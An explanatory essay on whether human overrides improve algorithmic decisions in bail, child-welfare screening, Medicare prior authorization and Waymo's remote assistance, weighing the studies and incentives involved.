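In bail and child-welfare screening, a statistical tool scores risk or recommends a decision, and a person decides every case. These tools are not agents, but a court that lets judges overrule a tool and a company that escalates cases to staff both need to know whether the person will decide better. Comparing people with algorithms is hard in bail because no later event reveals that a jailed defendant would have behaved well, whereas a cancer that radiologists miss usually comes to light. Even so, research on bail has produced some of the best evidence on whether people improve an algorithm's recommendations by overriding them.

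### What jail hides

American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the main risks of release are that the defendant misses court or commits a new crime. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the people the judge released, and eight of those 70 missed court. Nobody knows whether the other ten would have missed court, because the judge jailed them. The total number of missed court dates under the algorithm could be from 8 to 18, so it might be much better than the judge or much worse.

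This is the selective-labels problem again. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. Assuming that the ten would have behaved like released defendants with similar records could understate their risk, because the judge may have jailed them for something the records leave out, such as a threat to a witness.

### Borrowing outcomes from lenient judges

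Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around part of the problem by using differences in how often judges release people. Their main data came from New York City, where cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers start with the lenient judges' 90, whose outcomes they know, and remove the ten the algorithm rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. They then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judges' 80. If nine of the algorithm's 80 missed court and 12 of the strict judges' 80 did, the algorithm chose the ten additional defendants to jail better than the strict judges did.

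Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a full policy and estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. In their main analysis, "crime" means failing to appear in court. In the 2017 working-paper version, they report similar results in national data and conclude that judges seem to treat noise as signal.

The comparison assumes that cases are assigned to judges effectively at random, and that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at spotting risks that the records leave out. The algorithm starts from the lenient judges' choices, so any such skill would be wrongly counted as the algorithm's. The method can test only jailing more people than lenient judges do, not releasing people they jailed. The simulation re-ranks all defendants, so it has to estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants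 with similar records. The figures of 24.7% and 41.9% are therefore less certain than the finding that the algorithm ranks defendants better than judges do.

### What judges' overrides did

Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges who didn't have it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who had a tool and could overrule it. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6, separately for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail for anyone who scored 6 for the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges released 54% of those defendants and jailed 12% of those the tool recommended releasing.

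A judge might override the tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared the people she released with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

Some of that low-scoring group were in jail, so their outcomes were missing. But cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone in the group. For each judge, the researchers plotted the share of the group released against the share of those released who then missed court or were arrested. They drew a line through the points and extended it to 100% release to estimate the rate for the whole group. Without the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the tool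 could have been anything from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumed about the people in jail.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than if the tool had decided alone, an increase of about 15%. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 90% and 69% are shares of judges, not of overrides, so a judge in the 90% may still have made many good overrides.

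The first estimate is much firmer than the second. Allowing for sampling error, at least 78% of judges probably did worse than the tool, but the share who did worse than chance could be anywhere from about 41% to 97%. A rough calculation shows why the second estimate is so uncertain. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everybody, which implies that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released. It would be odd for judges to jail people who were safer than those they let go. If the true rate for everybody were 16.7%, which is within the margin of error, the rate for jailed defendants would be about 21%, and judges would have had some ability to identify the riskier defendants.

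The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They didn't override it less often than their colleagues, and didn't differ noticeably from them in experience, political party or legal training. Police work was the only background that predicted performance. Former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the better group.

The better judges seem to have stood out because of how they used information that the tool lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the original tool. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so the extra information was helping them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, probably because the extra information added noise. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing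 a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges placed more importance on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race.

A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, so the differences between judges were more than luck. But the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise, even with several years of data, for a court to identify its best judges and let only them override the tool.

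Fewer overrides also would not necessarily mean better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their previous behavior soon afterwards.

Recommendations can also change decisions without giving judges new information about risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a period when bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that this happened even though the underlying predictions had not changed. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences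 a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who follows it is blamed less if the defendant reoffends.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial can avoid much of this estimation by randomly choosing the cases in which judges see the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering 1,891 cases. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history. It recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying.

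The trial still can't show what a defendant on cash bail would have done with a signature bond, but it can show whether the score reduced errors. Suppose that, without the score, judges give signature bonds to 70 of 100 defendants, of whom 12 go on to miss court and 58 don't. With the score, they give them to 75 of another 100, of whom 14 miss court and 61 don't. Now let $G$ be the unknown number in each group who would attend court if given a signature bond. It is the same in both groups, apart from chance, because the assignment was random. The errors are the people released who missed court, plus the people given cash bail who would have attended:

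$$12 + (G - 58) = G - 46 \quad\text{without the score,}$$
$$14 + (G - 61) = G - 47 \quad\text{with it.}$$

Judges therefore made one fewer error per 100 cases with the score, whatever $G$ is.

In the real trial, the score made no significant difference to errors. Judges agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases when they couldn't see it and in 75.5% when they could, so they took some notice of it. But the same judge decided cases with and without the score, and may have learned its logic and applied it throughout, which would hide some of its effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on pretrial and sentencing decisions in *Man and Machine* and similarly concluded that such tools have had modest effects at most.

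Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. The tool never did so for any defendant, so they could only calculate a range. Even so, the tool clearly would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, especially on non-white defendants. Llama 3, a language model that received the same facts, was also too harsh.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they measured how well the judges and the algorithm ranked defendants. The Wisconsin comparison used the tool's own cut-off, which was stricter than the judge's. In cases where the judge didn't see the score, the tool recommended cash bail for 36.5% of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25.2%.

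That difference alone could account for the result on violent crime. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent offence. If 5% is also the share who would commit one after a signature bond, the tool would be wrong about at least 31.5% of defendants even if it identified everyone who would offend, while the judge would be wrong about at most 30.2% even if she missed them all. The true share may be a little higher, since some defendants were in jail and couldn't offend. A tool with a badly chosen cut-off can make more errors than a judge even if it ranks people better than she does, and a more lenient cut-off might fix that without any change to the score.

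### The Allegheny child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score for calls about possible child abuse or neglect since August 2016. Staff must investigate some calls by law, including those about sexual abuse. For the rest, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator or close the case. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps the screener by turning hundreds of items from public records into a score from 1 to 20.

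At first, the tool predicted whether the child would be removed from home and whether someone would call about the child again. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". The label was misleading, since staff could still close the case with a supervisor's approval. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) states that investigation was only the default, and that staff followed it in 61% of such cases between late 2016 and late 2018.

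The rules have changed since then. A second version, described by Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, changed the outcomes it predicted, the data it used and the policy around it. By April 2024, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), there was also a default for closing cases:

| | 2016–2017 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Removal from home, or another call | Removal from home within two years |
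| Default is to investigate | Removal score of 18–20 | Score of 18–20 and a child under 16 in the home |
| Default is to close the case | Never | Score of 1–12 and every child aged 7 or over |
| What the screener sees in high-risk cases | A score and a "mandatory" label | A "high-risk protocol" label without a score |

Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they do so regularly. Investigators never see the score, so it can't influence whether they later recommend removing a child. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as supporting staff rather than replacing them, but doesn't give the thresholds.

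### When the scores were wrong

During the tool's first months, a software fault entered zero for some facts about families. This made some scores too low or too high, though most were right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and checked whether staff had followed the faulty ones. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

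Staff responded to the tool by changing which calls they investigated. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among calls that should have had the "mandatory" label.

But screeners often departed from the score when it was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the others. When a family's true score was in the mandatory range, they were about equally likely to investigate whatever score appeared on the screen, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Investigators, who didn't see the score, then offered services to more than half of the families in the 11-to-15 range whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This is some evidence that the screeners were right, but it covers only families they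 chose to investigate, so the selective-labels problem remains.

Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the fault had wrongly pushed over the threshold for the "mandatory" label, compared with 66% of all calls with that label. At lower scores, staff treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones.

Staff may have been relying on their usual information and experience rather than detecting the errors. They could hear the caller and look up the family's correct records, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found similar independence in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones, but rarely changed a decision to match them.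 When they disagreed with a score, they said it was based too heavily on a family's history and missed the context.

De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who have only worked with the score would do as well. The rule changes are another reason for doubt. In 2017 screeners were still free to decide when a score was far too low, but under the 2024 rules such a score could make closing the case the default. Nobody has repeated the test under those rules, and running one deliberately with real children would be unethical.

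### Should people be able to override?

People's habit of trusting their own judgment over a score probably explains both the bail results and the hotline results. This habit helps when the score is faulty and the person has better information, but does harm when the score is sound and the person is reacting to noise. An organisation deciding whether to allow overrides therefore needs to know how often its tool is badly wrong.

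Suppose that overrides reduce accuracy by $a$ percentage points when the tool is working and raise it by $b$ points when it isn't, and that a share $f$ of cases have faulty scores. Overrides improve accuracy overall when

$$f\,b > (1-f)\,a, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad f > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ is 2.4, a figure loosely based on the bail study, and $b$ is 20, which is invented, then unlimited overrides help overall only if faults affect more than about 11% of cases. Few organisations would knowingly keep running a tool that failed that often. However, $a$ could be much smaller for staff who have good information of their own, as the hotline's staff did, and that would lower the threshold.

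There may be easier ways to find faults. Rechecking a sample of the tool's inputs against the original records would find the false zeros directly. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the fault in much the same way. Another way is to watch for unusual numbers of overrides, but this could easily miss a fault like Allegheny's. If 10% of calls in the 11-to-15 band had scores that were too low, the share investigated would rise only from 30% to 33%, which could pass for normal variation.

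One compromise is to allow overrides mainly when the judge or screener can identify information the tool didn't have. That could be a caller's account of last night's events or a record that contradicts the tool's inputs, but not an out-of-state address or general unease about the defendant. This rule fits the evidence on what the better bail judges did, but no study described here has tested it. A judge determined to override the tool could also almost always find a reason, so the court would still have to check how her overrides turned out.

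### Accuracy at what?

All these comparisons score human decisions on a single outcome, so some of the "errors" they count may be deliberate choices, made with good reason to weigh other outcomes. A judge may release a risky defendant because the defendant looks after children. She may care more about violence than about missed court dates, or want to avoid jailing Black defendants more often than white defendants who pose the same risk.

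For bail, Angelova and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that judges may weigh more than the risk of misconduct. The law in the city they studied tells judges to consider only that risk, so a judge with other aims is still falling short of her legal task. The results also barely changed when the researchers weighted offences by the harm they cause, with 91% of judges doing worse than the tool. About a third of judges had smaller gaps than the tool in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. The judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to have smaller racial gaps than it did, so the less accurate judges don't seem to have been giving up accuracy for fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise found that their algorithm could reduce crime and racial disparities together.

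The reply is limited because the researchers measured new crime by arrests. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, both the tool and the measure of fairness inherit the bias. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that the reply also doesn't carry over to sentencing, where judges may legitimately weigh several aims. Holding the release rate fixed doesn't determine how many people a court should jail. The choice between judge and tool also depends on how bad each kind of error is, which no statistical method can determine. In Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that on missed court dates the judge was clearly preferable to the tool if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below that ratio, the data couldn't show which was better.

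The objection is stronger in child welfare. The Allegheny score predicts whether a court will remove a child, which is a decision by the authorities rather than a direct measure of harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that screeners are supposed to consider other things, such as whether an investigator visited recently. So an override isn't necessarily a disagreement about risk.

The evidence on racial fairness mostly favours the tool. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that it reduced the gaps between Black and white children. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool. The county reports that the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk calls fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an earlier period with a simpler method and found no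 significant change in either direction. The county's review also cites a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, in which a similar tool reduced the racial gap in hospital stays for child injuries by 56%. That result deserves particular weight because a hospital stay doesn't depend on a screener's decision.

Some of the parents, lawyers and social workers whom researchers interviewed about such tools saw the scores as an extension of surveillance and thought the money would be better spent on families. The county replies that many of the concerns appear unjustified and cites the narrower racial gaps. But better predictions won't resolve a parent's objection to the county searching her records whenever someone reports her, because that objection isn't about accuracy.

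## Health-insurance decisions that a clinician must review before denial

In parts of American health insurance, software may approve a request for treatment by itself, but a clinician must review the case before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. This rule matters most in prior authorization, where a doctor asks the insurer to agree to pay before treating the patient. The rule applies only to denials, whereas supervisors in Allegheny can overrule the county's tool in either direction.

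### Why only denials go to a clinician

A wrongful denial can leave a patient in pain or let her condition get worse, while a wrongful approval wastes money and may expose her to treatment she doesn't need. If a wrongful denial costs 5,000, a wrongful approval costs 500, a review costs 50 and the clinician never errs, the threshold formula requires 99% confidence for the software to deny a request without review, but only 90% to approve one. At 95% confidence, the software should approve a request by itself but pass a denial to the clinician.

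A rule that sends every denial to a clinician is stricter, because it applies even when the software is 99.9% sure. One justification is that few insurers could prove their software was that accurate. Another is that an insurer already has a reason to check approvals, since a wrongful approval loses it money, whereas a wrongful denial saves it money and harms someone else.

The rule also keeps most of the time savings if most requests are approved. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, cites a Massachusetts insurer's pilot in which software processed 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time.

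The argument is weaker for expensive treatments. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites an estimate that Medicare's average spending on each use of a skin substitute, a covering for chronic wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. If a wrongful approval costs $21,200 and a review costs $50, the software should approve without review only when the approval is at least 99.8% likely to be correct. Approvals would then need a clinician about as often as denials do. Reviewing denials does not reduce improper payments, which KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts at 7.3% of traditional Medicare payments in 2026, or $34.0 billion, a figure that includes claims with inadequate paperwork.

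### The wording of WISeR and SB 1120

Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or disabled, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 CMS began testing it for 13 kinds of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, is due to run until the end of 2031. A private technology company handles the requests in each state.

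Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), a clinician with relevant expertise "must review every non-affirmation determination, although this requirement does not apply to affirmations." A non-affirmation is a decision that Medicare probably won't pay.

The California Legislature's *California SB 1120* (2024) took effect in 2025 and covers state-regulated health plans and insurers. Under the law, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary.

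| | WISeR | SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a clinician | Every non-affirmation | Denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds |
| What the clinician must consider | Medicare's coverage rules and the documents submitted | The doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances |
| Time limit | Three days for a first decision | Five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases |

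California's rule was broader at first. As introduced, the California Legislature's *CA SB1120* would have required a physician to supervise AI tools used in approvals as well as denials. Lawmakers later dropped a requirement that a clinician give final approval to every decision involving AI, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

The California law also covers some ways of withholding care without formally denying it. For example, an insurer that cuts a request for 20 days of rehabilitation to 10 has modified the request, so a clinician must make that decision. Under the law, the software can't rely solely on data about groups of patients. Under WISeR, an unanswered request doesn't count as a non-affirmation, so no clinician has to review it.

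A doctor whose WISeR prior-authorization request is rejected can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. But according to CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), she can't formally appeal until she has treated the patient, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. If the patient gives up on the treatment, there is therefore no denied claim to appeal.

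CMS is also considering exempting doctors from WISeR if at least 90% of their requests are affirmed. This would save work for doctors and reviewers, but nobody would check an exempt doctor's requests in advance, including the kind that reviewers used to reject.

### Paying vendors for denials that stand

CMS pays each WISeR vendor a percentage of the money the vendor saves Medicare. To calculate the savings, CMS multiplies the number of requests that never led to a paid claim by the average past payment for that service in the region. It then deducts a share for claims that Medicare's regular contractors would have refused anyway. A vendor earns nothing extra for denying the same request repeatedly within 120 days, and CMS takes back the payment if the doctor wins an appeal.

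A wrongful denial that nobody successfully challenges therefore earns a vendor as much as a correct one. CMS tries to counter this by cutting the pay of vendors with low quality scores, which take audit results into account. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and found that a low score reduces pay by only 5% to 10%.

Suppose a vendor earns $1,000 for each denial that stands and makes 1,000 correct denials, for a total of $1 million. If it adds 200 wrongful denials and doctors get half of them reversed, the other 100 raise its pay to $1.1 million. A 10% payment cut reduces that to $990,000, just enough to make the extra denials unprofitable, but a 5% cut leaves $1,045,000. If doctors challenge fewer of the denials, even the 10% cut isn't enough. CMS's power to withhold all payment or remove a vendor is probably the stronger deterrent.

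CMS's actuary warned that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article on HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy site that opposes the programme. When CMS previously paid auditors contingency fees, their denials produced a large backlog of appeals, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

### WISeR's first ten months

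The records EFF obtained mainly cover the first few months, when two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more requests than it approved. These numbers don't show how many denials were wrong, especially since CMS chose services it suspected doctors were overusing.

Delay is the best-documented problem. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, reports that CMS sent warnings or demands for information to four of the six vendors between January and March. The New Jersey vendor, Genzeon, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter. It took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Arizona's vendor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters. It blamed technical problems, which it said didn't affect clinical review. In a survey of 16 Washington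 hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be finished in about two weeks.

Doctors in Ohio also complained of waiting weeks for answers from their vendor, Innovaccer, whose online portal missed its deadline. Innovaccer's unfinished software created a risk of wrongful approvals as well. About a month before the launch, the company told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. The clinician rule allowed this because it doesn't apply to approvals, but approving every request can't prevent any of the waste that WISeR was designed to reduce.

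HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the programme's first six months, epidural steroid injections for pain fell by 15.0% in the six states relative to the rest of the country, and the other services covered by WISeR fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services outside the programme didn't change significantly, which makes prior authorization the likely cause of the decline. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may also have stopped requesting authorization, and a review of denials would miss their patients.

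A CMS official told CBS News that WISeR should reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care (*Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*). In May the Government Accountability Office concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. WISeR was still running in November under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December, and opponents could use the next spending bill to cut off its funding.

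### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

A clinician can satisfy the rule by signing whatever the software recommends. Two disputes are about whether this happened at large insurers.

Private insurers run a version of Medicare called Medicare Advantage. Existing rules require a physician or other suitable professional to review any denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, which sells these plans, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors and end coverage too early, and that employees who departed from the estimates risked discipline.

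UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies this. It told Becker's that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and helps staff tell families and caregivers what support a patient may need. It also said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. Even if the tool doesn't make the decision, its estimate could influence the person who does. A useful test would be to measure how often UnitedHealth's reviewers ended coverage on the date the tool predicted when the patient's own doctor wanted a later one.

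No court has decided whether the allegations are true. A judge let part of the case proceed in February 2025 (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, granting the families' requests at least partly in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In May the court reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed on behalf of other patients. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against claims that customers had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

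A Senate subcommittee investigated the wider industry and published its conclusions in October 2024. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* quotes the subcommittee's view that the data suggested Medicare Advantage insurers were "intentionally targeting" costly care after hospital stays. That conclusion carries more weight than an allegation in a lawsuit, but it doesn't establish what happened to the patients in the UnitedHealth case.

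### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked each diagnosis against a list of those Cigna accepted for the procedure. ProPublica reported that doctors then signed off on denying the mismatches in batches, without opening the patients' files.

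Cigna replied that the system used simple code-matching rather than AI and was meant to speed up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the checks came after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. A patient could still be left with the bill, however. Policyholders sued in California that year, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to continue. The judge did not find that Cigna had broken the law.

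Nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so decisions made that fast are hard to reconcile with medical review. Cigna's stronger argument is that checking a code doesn't require a medical review. The strength of that argument depends on whether the denial was about paperwork or the patient's need for the procedure. Under SB 1120, a clinician deciding medical necessity would have to consider the patient's history and circumstances.

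### Why successful appeals don't measure error

The families suing UnitedHealth claim that patients won more than 90% of their appeals of such denials. That figure covers only the denials that someone appealed, so it is not the error rate for all denials.

Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of those denials, and the appeal body, which we assume is always right, reverses 80. Those 80 denials were wrong and the other 20 were right, but any of the 9,900 denials that weren't appealed could also have been wrong. The 80% success rate on appeal is therefore compatible with anywhere from 80 to 9,980 wrong denials, or 0.8% to 99.8% of the total.

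This is another case of selective labels. Patients with strong cases and helpful doctors may be more likely to appeal, so the appealed denials could be wrong more often than the rest. Very ill patients may be the least able to appeal, which could bias the figure the other way. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the reviewer made a mistake. If the doctor left a scan out of the original request and sent it with the appeal, the denial may have been right on the evidence the reviewer had.

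WISeR makes appeals even less informative, because a doctor can appeal only after providing treatment that Medicare has indicated it won't pay for. Few clinics are likely to risk not being paid for a $21,200 skin substitute.

A random audit would give a much better estimate. If independent clinicians checked 400 of the 10,000 denials and found 60 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 15%, plus or minus about 3.5 percentage points. The auditors shouldn't see the original decision, since it could influence theirs. They should judge each request twice, first on the documents the reviewer had and then on the full medical record, to distinguish reviewer errors from missing paperwork. A similar audit of approvals would measure wrongful approvals, which the one-sided rule doesn't cover.

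CMS plans to audit whether WISeR vendors follow Medicare's coverage rules. To measure error fairly, it would need to choose cases at random and report results for approvals and denials separately.

### How to spot nominal review

Time per case is the easiest warning sign to collect, but the average can mislead, because a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a few hard cases may sign hundreds of others in seconds each. Computer logs could show how many denials she signed without opening the patient's file, and how many she signed within the same minute.

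The reversal rate, which is the share of the software's proposed denials that a reviewer turns into approvals, should be calculated for each reviewer. If cases are assigned at random and reviewers typically reverse 10%, a careful reviewer would have about a 0.5% chance of reversing none of 50 proposed denials. If every reviewer has a low rate, the software may be good, or the reviewers may all be signing without reading. The performance measures that CMS lists for WISeR compare vendors rather than individual reviewers, so they could miss a reviewer who signs every proposed denial.

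Neither measure shows whether the reversals were correct, and a reviewer who knew her employer was watching could slow down or reverse a few cases at random. Lonkar's check on reviewers is harder to fake. Here it would add old requests that independent clinicians agreed should be approved to the reviewer's cases, presented as if the software had recommended denial. If she denies 15 out of 20 of these, her review offers patients little protection, however long she spends on each case.

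## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for help

A robotaxi that stops at a junction to request help holds up the traffic behind it within seconds, whereas a Medicare request can wait three days for a clinician. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026 and about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time to respond to their requests, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is usually enough staff, but during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested help at once that some stood waiting in the street.

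### What the cars ask

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of roadworks with an unusual pattern of cones, where the car may ask remote staff which lane the cones are meant to close. A staff member sees live video from the car's outside cameras, which she can rewind, and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. She can answer the question, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

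Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that its cars request help when a situation is ambiguous and more context might be useful, even if they could confidently proceed. Staff don't watch the cars for trouble, so they have no routine way to notice when the software is wrong and doesn't request help. The software stays in control while it waits for a reply and usually resolves the question before one arrives. It can also reject the advice or delay following it, for example when a cyclist is about to enter the suggested path.

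Remote driving, by contrast, means that a person steers and brakes from a distance. Waymo says it has never used remote driving on the road. It has a tool that would let specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but hasn't used it outside training. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to the Philippines, where about half its remote staff work. Such delays matter much less when staff are only helping a car identify a closed lane.

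Remote staff's advice can still determine what the car does. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by NTSB, the federal transport-safety investigator. Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice.

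The car had already stopped, so it would have done better not to ask. One remedy would be a one-sided rule like the one for insurance denials. An answer to stay stopped could take effect at once, but an answer to drive past a possible school bus would need a second person's agreement.

All seven companies that Markey asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars, so nobody outside the companies can calculate an escalation rate. Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen, but did not give the rate. It also said it measures whether staff answer correctly, but gave him no results.

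### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. The 95% figure implies about three serious crashes instead of 58. Chance can noticeably affect a count that small, but if the human benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. In an earlier update covering 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. These comparisons count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

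Researchers who compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers have to account for differences in reporting, because Waymo must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers never mention to the police. Kusano and colleagues (2024) built their human benchmark from police crash databases and corrected for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Their 2025 study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts that reduction at 96% and describes the study as peer-reviewed.

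Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than newer cars with driver-assistance features.

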